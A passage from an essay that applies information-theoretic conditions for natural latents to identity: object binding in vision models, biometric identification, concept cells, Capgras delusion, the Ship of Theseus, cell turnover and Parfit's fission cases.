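| Always "different" | None | 72.6% | 0.85 bits |

The poor result for MAE suggests that this ability depends on the training, since MAE is also a large Vision Transformer.

For the object to be a redund, each patch on its own would have to reveal which object it belongs to, which is harder than judging whether two patches belong together. Li and colleagues also tried a probe that assigned each patch to an object separately and then compared the answers, and it did worse than the pairwise probe. But individual embeddings do contain some information about which object a patch belongs to. In a test with four identical red cars, the embeddings of matching patches differed consistently enough from car to car to separate the cars into clusters.

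Since the cars look the same, Li and colleagues think the model initially uses position to tell them apart. In another test image with several red cars, the middle layers distinguished individual cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped them.

The results don't show that a small square of an image reveals its object by itself. DINOv2-Large did best about three-quarters of the way through its layers, by which point each embedding can include information from the whole image. Any redundancy is therefore partly a product of the model's own processing. (Neither this study nor the next one mentions natural latents.)

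The model seems to use the object information. Shuffling the part of the embeddings that the probe relied on lowered a standard score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. Adding the correct object information raised it to 37.0%.

In the preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) argues that overall accuracy hides how much the result depends on distance. Accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Distance explains most of the difference. For the largest objects in DINOv3, a newer model, the probe gave an average probability of 0.74 that two patches belonged together when they were within 3 patches of each other, but only 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 patches apart. The probability fell similarly with distance for objects of other sizes. The size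 of the drop is uncertain, since it ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the type of probe.

For patches on the same object, Singal found that the probe's probability of "same object" levels off at long distances, and interprets this as a weaker signal that doesn't depend on distance. On a second dataset it levelled off at about 0.43. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so 0.43 slightly favours "different", but it is hard to interpret without the figure for equally distant patches on different objects.

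The evidence is clearer that the probe confuses objects of the same kind. It was 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same class, such as two chairs, than when they didn't. The gap was almost the same after Singal matched the pairs for distance. A simpler test based only on embedding similarity had a gap of 5 to 6 points, so general resemblance explains less than half of the confusion.

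## Does each kind of observation identify a person on its own?

A print of one fingertip may be enough to identify a person, even though a hand doesn't show where its owner's foot is. About 8 billion people are alive. If each of them is equally likely to have left the print, the identity variable has an entropy of log₂ 8,000,000,000, or about 33 bits. This means 33 yes-or-no questions can identify anyone if each answer halves the number of candidates.

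Ordinary facts about a person quickly supply these bits. Someone's sex supplies 1 bit, their birthday 8.5, and living in a particular town of 80,000 people 16.6. Together these give about 26 bits, which leaves about 110 people. Adding the year of birth would usually leave one or two. The bits add up like this only when the facts are roughly independent. For example, someone who already knows a person's street learns nothing from the name of the town.

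Redundancy is more demanding than this, because each observable has to supply nearly all 33 bits by itself.

### Faces, irises and fingerprints

Programs that recognize faces, irises and fingerprints all convert an image into a template, a compact set of measurements, and then rank the people in a database by how similar their templates are to the new one. A face program uses a neural network to compute the template. An iris program uses the fine texture of the coloured ring around the pupil, and a fingerprint program uses the pattern of ridges on the skin.

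The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such programs on images that it keeps from the developers. Each row of the table gives the result for one program.

| Observation | People in the database | Failed searches | Most uncertainty that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.04 bits |
| One iris | 500,000 | 0.83% | 0.2 bits |
| Both irises | 500,000 | 0.37% | 0.1 bits |
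| Both index fingers | 1.6 million | 0.02% | 0.007 bits |
| All ten fingers | 5 million | 0.3% | 0.1 bits |

The fingerprint figures come from NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026), which tested a program from NEC. NIST published the iris figures in May 2026. In both tests, a search fails if the right person isn't at the top of the list. The face figure dates from 2023, when a program from Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of police portraits, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

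The last column uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If a fraction e of searches among N equally likely people fail, then:

H(identity | image) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. It measures the uncertainty about whether the search has failed. The other term accounts for the difficulty of finding the right person if the search has failed. The redundancy error is at most the sum of the two terms, provided that the person is in the database.

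All these limits are small, but the rows can't be used to rank the methods because NIST used different sets of images, which is also why ten fingers appear to do worse than two. The best figure in the table, 0.02%, represents failures for only about two people, since NIST ran about 10,000 searches for people whose index fingers were in the database.

The task is harder when the person may not be in the database, because the program must also recognize when nobody matches. NIST sets a similarity threshold for this. If the threshold lets at most one search in a thousand return a false match, the fingerprint program still misses only 0.02% of pairs of index fingers. The iris program misses 0.61% with both eyes and 11.3% with one.

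None of these databases holds 8 billion people. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of candidates, the threshold that gives one false match per thousand searches of 1.6 million people would give about five in every search of the whole world. At that threshold, two fingers would supply between 30 and 31 bits, just short of the 33 needed. A stricter threshold would supply more bits but miss more true matches.

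These tests also use fairly good images. With marks from crime scenes, NIST found much higher miss rates of 18% and 53% for two programs from one developer, even though the threshold allowed ten times as many false matches.

In *Face Recognition*, a talk that is the most recent official account of the subject, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) states that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the program is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is good enough. These conditions exclude most of the ways a search can fail, which makes the claim less impressive. Grother also tried difficult photographs of himself, searching for his 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people. Programs found the portrait from a photograph taken in full profile, but with another photograph it wasn't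 among the top 50 candidates.

How much a face reveals also depends on the person or program examining it. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, report that the miss rate of one developer's programs in a database of 1.6 million people fell from 31% in 2018 to less than 0.3% in 2023. Since people's faces didn't become more distinctive in those five years, the improvement came from the later program extracting information that the earlier one missed.

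### DNA, voices and movements

A person's DNA contains far more than 33 bits, and nearly every cell with a nucleus has a copy. Forensic laboratories usually measure only the lengths of short repeated sequences at about 20 places in the genome. If one unrelated person in ten matched at each place, independently of the other places, the chance of matching at all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰, which corresponds to about 66 bits. A chance match among 8 billion unrelated people would then be extremely unlikely. A laboratory is far more likely to mix up two samples, so its error rate is much higher than the probability of a chance match.

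A voice depends on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, and on habits of speech. Grother's list of NIST's benchmarks includes searches of large databases for faces, irises and fingerprints, but only one-to-one comparisons for voices. A one-to-one comparison is enough to check whether a caller is the account holder she claims to be, but picking her out of a crowd is much harder. If a program wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, a match supplies about 10 bits of identifying information, and a search among a million people would return about 1,000 strangers.

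Movements can identify people too. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four of these locations were enough to single out 95% of the people. Picking out one person from 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so each location supplied about 5 bits on average.

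In the fingerprint and iris tests, the program has to match a new image to an old one. In the phone study, de Montjoye and colleagues instead checked whether any other record contained the same four points. Their result shows that people's movements are distinctive, but not that last year's movements would identify the same person this year. Someone who moves to another city could leave four equally distinctive points there, and they would match nothing in the old record.

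### Somebody has to link the observations

Suppose the police have the fingerprints of 1,000 people, and a bank has recordings of the same people's voices. Neither file contains names. Each fingerprint or recording picks out one person within its own file, but nobody can tell which fingerprint goes with which voice, and better scanners and microphones would hardly help. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways to pair them, so finding the right pairing takes about 8,500 bits of information, or 8.5 bits per person.

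The fingerprint and the voice determine the same identity variable only for someone whose background information includes a register in which either one leads to the same entry. Without that register, a fingerprint and a voice share very little information, so a natural latent over the two would contain almost nothing.

The register therefore links different observations of a person, as geometry links different observations of a chair. An observer can learn a chair's geometry once and use it for every chair of that model, but has to learn the link between a fingerprint and a voice separately for each person.

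India's national identity system, Aadhaar, shows how people make such links on a large scale. By 2018 it covered 1.2 billion residents, according to Grother and colleagues, and checked for duplicates using two irises and ten fingers, sometimes with the face. When one person looks into a camera and puts their fingers on a scanner in the same sitting, the official can see that the eyes and fingers belong to one body. The link therefore depends on the continuity of the body, as tracking an object does. Linking a DNA sample to a voice recording similarly requires that someone took the swab from the person who was speaking, or that a chain of records connects the two.

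DNA is a partial exception, since it gives clues to sex, ancestry and some features of appearance. It can also lead to a relative whose DNA is on file, but the investigator then relies on the relative's entry and a family tree. The phone records likewise contain no names. To find out who made a journey, someone has to know, for example, who lives at the address where the phone is at night.

### Two photographs from the same day

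Identity is a poor mediator between observations made at the same time. Two photographs of Alice taken on the same day show the same haircut and sunburn, and probably the same coat. If she picks one of eight coats at random each morning, someone who knows that both photographs show Alice can still learn 3 bits about the second from the first. Photographs from different weeks may show different coats, but if both are from 2010, they show her at about the same age.

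The iris tests give a rough measure of this. Searches with one eye fail 0.83% of the time, and using both eyes lowers this only to 0.37%. That is about 50 times the 0.007% expected if the two eyes failed independently. NIST's *IREX 10* explains that the camera photographs both eyes at almost the same instant, so a blink or a movement spoils both images.

The fingerprint results are similar. At the threshold of one false match per thousand searches, the program misses 0.32% of people when given the four fingers of the left hand and 0.11% when given those of the right. If these failures were independent, it would miss about 0.0004% when given both hands. It actually misses 0.02%, again more than 50 times as many. This is weaker evidence because 0.02% is about two people, and mislabelled records could account for them.

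As with the heat of a chair, we can treat the day's coat, haircut and health as background information. We can also choose observations that don't both depend on them. A cold changes Alice's voice but not her fingerprints. For someone who has the register, identity is therefore a better mediator between a voice and a fingerprint than between two photographs taken the same afternoon.

### Who she is and what she is like

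A fingerprint that singles out Alice supplies 33 bits of information, but none about her memories, desires or personality. If Bob knows her well, he can use the print to find her name and then recall that she loves sailing. A stranger with the same print and a complete register would learn only her name, because the fact about sailing comes from Bob's memory.

Whether a person's name mediates between observations also depends on what the observer already knows about that person. Suppose a café sells eight drinks, and Alice always orders her favourite. Bob knows her favourite, so once he knows the customer is Alice, Monday's order gives him no new information about Tuesday's, and her name mediates between the two. For a stranger who knows her name but not her taste, Monday's order supplies all 3 bits of Tuesday's, so her name does not mediate.

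A fuller concept of Alice, one that included her tastes and memories, would explain much more of what she does. But it wouldn't be a redund over her fingerprint and her voice, because nobody could recover it from either. It would need richer observables, such as two long conversations or two months of her diary. (This contrast between a label and a fuller concept applies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to people, which their examples don't do.)

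### Twins, look-alikes, age and impostors

Identical twins start with the same genome, so a standard forensic DNA test can't tell them apart. But *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (Jonsson et al., 2021) found that twins differed by an average of 5.2 mutations from early development. In about 15% of pairs, one twin had a substantial number of these mutations that the other lacked. Finding so few differences among about 3 billion letters requires sequencing the whole genome, and a mutation helps distinguish the twins only if it is present in the cells that the laboratory tests.

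Grother and colleagues put the share of Americans who are identical twins at 0.7%. If a DNA profile leaves 1 bit of doubt for each of them and none for anyone else, the average over the population is only 0.007 bits. The redundancy condition is about averages, so DNA passes it easily, even though a profile can't show which of two identical twins it came from.

According to Grother and colleagues, iris recognition programs don't confuse twins, but twins and siblings limit how well a face can identify a person. They show that two leading face recognition programs wrongly matched close relatives, giving them scores that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people would reach.

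Unrelated people can also look alike, and Grother and colleagues report that the chance of a false match can differ between groups by a factor of 1,000. They found higher rates among women, the elderly, and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, so the same program can get much less information from one person's face than from another's.

Look-alikes matter most when the person sought isn't in the database. An investigator who asks for the closest candidates then gets a list of only innocent people, and a larger database tends to contain closer look-alikes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant,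 although the woman in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant.

Ageing makes it harder to match old and new photographs of the same person. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, describes results in which 45 of 105 programs were more than 99% accurate with a database of 1.6 million people. Only three were that accurate when the database grew to 3 million and at least 12 years separated the photographs. Young people's faces change fastest. In one test that Grother and colleagues present, the miss rate after ten years was 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males, apparently for people first photographed in their teens.

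An impostor can deliberately fool face recognition by wearing a mask or holding up somebody else's photograph. Two people can also blend their faces into one picture and use it to apply for a passport. Every modern face recognition program that NIST tested was vulnerable to such blends, and Grother and colleagues mention more than 1,000 reported cases across the European Union. Measuring the passport picture more accurately wouldn't reveal which of the two people is carrying the passport, because the picture resembles both.

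### Cells that respond to one person

People recognize their friends from a glimpse, a voice on the phone or a name on an envelope, so the brain must link these somehow. Some of the most direct evidence comes from epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed these patients pictures while recording from individual cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to very different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

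In *Explicit encoding of multimodal percepts by single neurons in the human brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga and colleagues found cells that responded to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. Researchers now call these concept cells. A computer voice spoke the names, so the experiment didn't test whether the cells also respond to the person's own voice.

A name doesn't resemble a face, so a cell that responds to both must depend on a link the patient has learned, just as matching a fingerprint to a voice depends on a record that links them. The brain can form such links quickly. Some cells responded to the experimenters, whom the patients had known for only a day or two.

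Some of these cells respond to more than one person or place, however. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. In *Rapid encoding of new memories by individual neurons in the human brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) taught patients to associate a picture of a person with a picture of a place. After a few trials, many cells that had responded to only one of the pictures also began to respond to the other. If a cell fires for both a relative and the Eiffel Tower, its activity alone doesn't show which one the patient is looking at.

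Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated in 2008 that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, and that one of these cells responds to perhaps 50 to 150 of them. Learning that a particular cell has fired therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of about 200, or 7.6 bits of information. Identifying one thing among 20,000 takes 14.3 bits, so an observer would need to record from several cells. If the brain holds an identity variable, it is probably a pattern over many cells. The recordings are good evidence that different observations of a person lead to overlapping patterns, but experimenters can record from only a few cells and show a limited number of pictures.

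### A familiar face on a stranger

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse or parent. They still recognize the face. A patient may agree that the woman in the kitchen looks exactly like his wife and still insist that she is somebody else.

In *Accounting for delusional misidentifications* (1990), Ellis and Young proposed that patients with Capgras delusion have lost the emotional response that normally accompanies a familiar face. Ellis, Young and colleagues tested this in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997). Most people sweat slightly more when they see a face they know, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The five patients with the delusion showed no difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces. This fits the prediction, but with only five patients the result is no more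 than suggestive.

The missing response can't fully explain Capgras delusion. *Double dissociation between overt and covert face recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) described patients with damage to the front of the brain who also lacked this response, yet recognized familiar people and didn't think they were impostors. Many psychologists therefore suppose that the delusion involves a further fault in how patients evaluate an implausible idea.

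The theory can also describe the delusion, although the psychologists don't use its terms. A man who believes in a perfect double of his wife expects the double to have her face, scar and handwriting. Each match is then as likely with the double as with his wife, so no number of matches can change his mind. The features that would normally determine his identity variable no longer do.

Some patients fail to identify a person from one kind of observation but succeed from another. In *Capgras syndrome*, Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997) describe a young man who, after a head injury, took his parents for impostors when he saw them. When they telephoned him, he accepted that they were his parents.

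## What happens to the evidence of identity when parts are replaced one by one?

According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of their hero Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed. Philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. If both the repaired ship and the reassembled one are Theseus's ship, he argued, there are "two ships numerically the same, which is absurd".

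Repairs remove some of the evidence of which ship this is. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss this case, but we can apply their conditions to a simple model of it.

### A thousand planks

Suppose Theseus's ship is one of eight built to the same plans. Each has 1,000 planks, and the builders stamped each plank with its ship's number. Each month, carpenters replace 10 planks on each ship with unstamped ones. They choose the planks at random, so some of the planks they remove are already unstamped.

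Picking out one of eight ships takes 3 bits. On the day of the launch, any plank supplies all 3, so the identity variable is a perfect redund over the planks. After n months, a plank still has its stamp with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a plank without one leaves the full 3 bits of doubt. For a random group of k planks, the redundancy error is therefore about:

3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)ᵏ bits

| Months since launch | Original planks left | Doubt after seeing one plank | Doubt after seeing 50 planks | Doubt after seeing half the ship |
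|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 0.34 bits | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.5 bits | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 298 | 5% | 2.85 bits | 0.23 bits | practically 0 |
| 600 | 0.2% | 2.99 bits | 2.7 bits | 0.9 bits |

After 298 months, or nearly 25 years, only one plank in 20 is original, but a random group of 50 still has about a 92% chance of containing at least one original. A single plank leaves more than 1 bit of doubt after about 40 months, while a group of 50 takes about 380 months to reach that point. The group has to be random because if the carpenters rebuilt the bow after a collision, 50 neighbouring planks from the bow might all be new.

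As long as the carpenters cut each new plank to match the old one, the ship's form, the arrangement of its planks, stays as redundant after 60 years as it was at the launch. But as with the geometry of a factory-made chair, you could never use it to tell which of the eight ships this was.

### Small losses that add up

The ship shares 99% of its planks with the ship of a month earlier, 30% with the ship of ten years earlier, and 0.2% with the ship of 50 years earlier.

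Suppose each plank has a grain pattern worth 40 bits, and a logbook records which planks the carpenters replaced. The grain of the whole ship in month t, Gₜ, then contains 40,000 bits, and one month's repairs remove 400 of them. For a chain of months, the losses obey a simple rule:

H(G₀ | Gₙ) ≤ H(G₀ | G₁) + H(G₁ | G₂) + … + H(Gₙ₋₁ | Gₙ)

If each step loses at most ε bits, n steps lose at most nε. After 100 months this limit reaches 40,000 bits, so it no longer guarantees that any of the original grain is recoverable. The actual loss by then is about 63%, because some repairs replace planks that were no longer original. Alice saw the ship at its launch, and each observer in a long line after her saw it a month later than the one before. Neighbors in the line might agree almost completely, but Bob, at the far end, might know almost nothing about the grain that Alice saw.

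A harbour master who inspects the ship every month can still keep track of it, because each time he recognizes the 990 or so planks he saw the month before. But his errors can accumulate too. If he has a 0.1% chance each month of confusing the ship with another, the chance of at least one mistake in 298 months is 26%.

### Hobbes's second ship

Now suppose a collector has kept every stamped plank from Theseus's ship. After about 60 years, when the carpenters have probably replaced the last of them, he builds a second ship from the old planks. Both ships have the same form, but the stamps point to the reassembled ship as the original, while the unbroken path and the form that the carpenters maintained along it point to the repaired one.

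Suppose the two ships are at an east and a west berth, and Alice and Bob know this story but not which ship is where. Alice examines one plank from the ship at the east berth, finds a stamp, and concludes that this is the reassembled ship. Bob recovers the same bit from different evidence. He reads in the harbour log that the ship at the west berth has been in service for 60 years, so he concludes that the reassembled ship is at the east berth.

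Alice might call the ship with the old planks "Theseus's ship", while Bob gives that name to the one with the unbroken history. The theorem allows this because a natural latent is unique only up to relabelling. Each can work out which ship the other means, and they are guaranteed to agree on anything that both kinds of evidence reveal, including which ship has the old wood and which has the unbroken path. They may still disagree about which one is Theseus's ship, and examining the planks or the log again wouldn't settle that.

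Philosophers disagree in the same way. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) quote David Wiggins, who called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical", and Brian Smart, who thought the repaired ship was obviously the original. Theodore Scaltsas suggested that people have no settled rule because the two kinds of evidence rarely conflict in everyday life. This seems to me to explain only why some people hesitate, since many people don't hesitate at all.

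### How quickly the body replaces its cells

An adult has about 30 trillion cells and replaces about 330 billion of them a day. That is roughly 1%, the share of its parts that the ship replaces in a month. The journalist Mark Fischetti describes the result after 80 to 100 days as "the equivalent of a new you", because the body has by then made as many new cells as it contains.

The phrase is misleading, because most of the new cells belong to a few short-lived types. Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, found that 80 to 90% of the cells replaced each day are blood cells. All the cells replaced in a day weigh about 80 grams. Fat and muscle cells make up 72% of the body's cell mass, and Fischetti gives their average lifespans as 12 and 50 years, respectively.

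Radiocarbon dating shows how long other cells last. Nuclear tests between 1955 and 1963 greatly increased the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and the level has fallen since. People take in this carbon with their food, and a cell's DNA keeps the level from when the cell formed.

*Neocortical neurogenesis in humans is restricted to development* (Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues, 2006) used this method on the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans* (Ernst and Frisén, 2015) reports that cortical neurons are as old as the person, even after a stroke. In the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, people replace less than 1% of their neurons in 100 years.

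The hippocampus, which is important for memory, may be an exception. Radiocarbon measurements suggest that it gains 700 new neurons a day and that most neurons in one part of it are replaced during life. But *Understanding the Real State of Human Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis* describes a 2018 study that detected no young neurons in adult brain tissue.

Heart muscle cells lie between these extremes. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* gives a replacement rate of about 1% a year at age 20, falling to 0.5% in old age. At a steady 0.75%, a person would replace about 31% of these cells in 50 years.

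A cell can survive while its molecules change, and a University of Virginia School of Medicine (2021) news note on Sender and Milo's study points out that this happens even in long-lived heart and brain cells. The core of the eye's lens, however, keeps its original proteins. In *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines*, Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008) measured radiocarbon in the lens cores of 13 people who had died. Leaving out one person born in 1922, long before the nuclear tests, they could estimate the year of birth to within about 1.5 years. By the growth rates in their model, about three-quarters of the protein in an 80-year-old's lens core dates from before the age of four, and the rest was added later without replacing the original protein.

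The body also differs from the model ship in that it marks its new parts. Hardly any cells in a drop of Alice's blood are more than a year old, yet the drop still identifies her because dividing cells copy her genome. It is as if the carpenters stamped the ship's number on every new plank. Any single plank would then identify the ship, however many had been replaced, but the stamp would no longer show that the wood was original.

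### Parfit's spectra

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early 20th century think that people persist through some kind of psychological continuity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On this view, a future person is you if they inherit your memories, beliefs and other mental features in the right way. Others think that people persist through the continuity of the body or the living organism.

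In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tested both views with imaginary operations. His *physical spectrum* is a range of cases in which scientists replace some of his cells with exact duplicates. They replace 1% in a case near one end and 50% in the middle. At the far end, they destroy his whole body and build a replica from new matter. In every case, the person who wakes up has Parfit's memories and character.

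If survival requires enough of the original body, there must apparently be a critical percentage, so that a few cells make the difference between life and death. Parfit found this hard to believe, especially since nobody could ever discover what the percentage was. Someone who believes in psychological continuity can avoid the problem by saying that the person survives in every case.

That way out isn't available in his *combined spectrum*, where the new cells are instead copies of the cells Greta Garbo had at 30. Replacing a few cells produces someone very like Parfit with a few of Garbo's traits. As more are replaced, less of Parfit's psychology remains, until the result is only a replica of Garbo. He clearly survives when a few cells are replaced and clearly doesn't when all of them are. Parfit concluded that in between, the question "Is it still me?" has no definite answer. We could know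 exactly which cells and memories came from whom, and there would be nothing more to find out.

One reply is that there is a sharp line. Richard Swinburne, who believes that people have immaterial souls, thinks the resulting person either is Parfit or isn't, even if no observer can tell. Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness provides a sharp line without appealing to souls. Parfit's argument resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap until it stops being one, and Williamson holds that words like "heap" have exact boundaries that we can't know. Another reply is that identity can matter even if its boundary is blurred. Parfit's case that identity is unimportant depends more on what happens when a person divides.

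The conditions for natural latents suggest what observers could agree on in the middle of the combined spectrum. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask the person about 25 different memories, chosen at random, and name whoever supplied most of those 25 as the main source. If 25% of all the memories are Garbo's, each names the wrong source about 0.3% of the time. At 45%, each is wrong 31% of the time, and they disagree in 42% of cases. At 50%, they disagree half the time.

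The *proportion* of Garbo's memories is a better latent. It resembles the bias of Carol's coin, with each memory as a flip, and Alice and Bob can estimate it more precisely by asking more questions. They can expect to agree roughly on the proportion even where they can't agree on a yes-or-no answer. This fits Parfit's conclusion, although he didn't use these terms. It isn't an argument against Swinburne, because the souls he posits needn't affect anything Alice and Bob can observe.

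### Replacing neurons one at a time

Parfit also compared two ways of replacing every part of a brain with a healthy duplicate. In one, a surgeon replaces 1% of the brain in each of 100 operations. In the other, the surgeon takes out all the old parts before putting in any new ones. The final brain is the same in both cases.

Many people would expect to survive the gradual procedure but not the sudden one. In the gradual procedure, successive stages share 99% of the brain, and each new part works alongside old ones for a while. Parfit doubted that this could matter so much. Peter Unger gives it more weight, because a brain that changes gradually can absorb each new part before it loses the next old one. Examining the final brain wouldn't settle whether the person survived, since the two procedures differ only in how they produce it.

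David Chalmers used a similar case to argue about consciousness in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The argument runs as follows:

1. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including what they say about their experiences.
2. If the final silicon brain has no conscious experience, the experience must have disappeared suddenly or faded gradually.
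3. It is implausible that swapping one neuron could end all experience suddenly.
4. If the experience faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only a dull pink but sincerely reported a bright red. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person with nothing wrong with their thinking could be so mistaken.
5. The silicon brain is therefore probably conscious.

John Searle, who discussed such replacements earlier, thought that experience could shrink away while outward behaviour continued, so he would reject step 4. Peter Godfrey-Smith questions whether the replacement is possible, because a neuron's work depends on chemical details that a chip may not reproduce. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that *somebody* is conscious at the end. A person who thinks survival requires a living brain could accept the argument and still deny that the original person survived.

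People's cortical neurons last a lifetime, so ordinary life doesn't include the cell-by-cell version of this experiment. It does include a slower version, in which neurons replace many of their molecules, and hardly anyone thinks this kills the person.

### What people say about the ship

Rose and colleagues studied how people in different cultures judge the ship by telling them about a man named John and his rowboat, *Drifter*. Over thirty years, John replaced every plank. He kept the old planks and then built a second boat from them. Two friends disagreed about which boat was *Drifter*, and participants had to side with one friend.

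The team surveyed 2,722 people in 22 locations and excluded 296 who had misunderstood the story. Of the rest, 64% chose the repaired boat. The figure was 82% in Italy, while people in Mongolia were evenly divided. Among 56 Nasa people in Colombia, 71% chose the boat made from the old planks. Among 38 Bedouins in Israel, 63% also chose that boat, but the sample is too small to rule out an even split. On average, people were about 79% sure of their answer, whichever boat they chose.

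Rose and colleagues conclude that people use both continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) objects that the survey doesn't show whether the case is a genuine puzzle, because people can disagree without any one of them feeling pulled both ways, and the survey allowed only two answers. In later surveys of English speakers that also allowed "both", between 44% and 71% chose it. Most of those people apparently kept track of the wood and the history separately, as Alice and Bob can.

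People's answers also depend on whether each boat works. Rose (2021), in *Mentalizing Objects*, describes versions of the story in which only one boat works properly. People tended to say that this boat was the original, whether its planks were old or new. They showed the same pattern for organisms and a similar one for a glowing rock smashed into three pieces. They thought the rock had survived if the microbes inside it began to glow again, but not if the microbes died.

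Rose thinks that people see purposes throughout nature, and that philosophers should therefore give these judgements no weight in theories of what objects are. The judgements are still good evidence of how people use words like "same", and whether Alice and Bob will pick out the same boat depends on that usage.

People's judgments of identity also depend on the kind of object. In experiments that Rips and Hespos review, seven-year-olds and adults considered an object whose parts had been replaced, with the old parts reassembled elsewhere. They thought the one with new parts was the original if the object was a starfish-like creature, but chose the one with the old parts if it was a star-shaped paperweight.

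Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman developed a theory that could cover all these cases. As Rips explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*, people first ask whether a later object is a close enough causal continuation of the earlier one, and then whether it is closer than any rival. The shreds of a magazine fail the first test, even though they came from the magazine. Both of Hobbes's ships may pass it, so the answer depends on which is closer to the original.

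The team fitted a numerical version of the theory to people's judgements about an iceberg that broke into two pieces of various sizes. They also asked people which branch of a forked road or river was the continuation of the trunk. As the theory predicts, the answers depended both on how well the better branch fitted and on how much better it fitted than the other. For the ship, however, the theory doesn't predict how much weight people will give to the planks and how much to the history, so it is equally compatible with the Italian majority and the Nasa majority.

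## What happens when one person divides into two?

The two ships in Hobbes's story had different claims to be Theseus's ship, since one had the unbroken history and the other had the old planks. Philosophers have also described cases in which both candidates have exactly the same claim. Most of these involve a person who divides, and philosophers call them fission cases.

### One brain in two heads

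In the 1950s, Bernard Williams imagined a man whose apparent memories all fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If the same thing happened to a second man, each would have an equally good claim to be Fawkes, but they couldn't both be him. Williams concluded that psychological continuity is never enough to make someone the same person, and that a person must also keep the same body.

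David Wiggins made the problem harder in 1967 by imagining an operation in which a surgeon divides a person's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the original person's character and seem to remember the same life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the version in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, where the patient is a triplet whose two brain halves work identically. Each half goes to a sibling whose own brain is beyond repair.

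Let's call the patient Vera and the survivors Lefty and Righty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. There seem to be only three things that could have happened to Vera, and Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, finds a difficulty with each:

1. *Vera is neither survivor.* People have lived on after losing half of their brain. So Vera would apparently survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It is hard to see why she should fail to survive because the other half did well too. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
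2. *Vera is one of them.* The halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make her Lefty and not Righty.
3. *Vera is both.* Identity is transitive, so if Vera is Lefty and Vera is Righty, then Lefty is Righty. But Lefty could be in Oslo while Righty is in Lima, so they are two people.

One can try to rescue the third answer by saying that Lefty and Righty *together* are Vera, just as the Pope's crown consists of three crowns. Parfit thought this made sense but created absurd counting problems. If Lefty and Righty fought a duel, we would have to say three people were fighting, one on each side and one on both. If Lefty died, we could hardly say whether one person or two remained.

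### One past and two branches

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss fission, but we can apply their conditions to a simple model of it. Suppose Vera's memories at the time of the operation contain 10,000 bits. From then on, each survivor gains 10 bits of new memories a day, independently of the other, and neither forgets anything. A long interview with either survivor reveals everything that survivor remembers, and the interviews have nothing else in common.

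A year after the operation, Alice interviews Lefty and Righty, and so does Bob. The natural latent depends on which of the four interviews we compare:

| Interviews compared | Natural latent | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One with Lefty, one with Righty | The life before the operation | 10,000 bits |
| Both with Lefty | That life and Lefty's year since | 13,650 bits |
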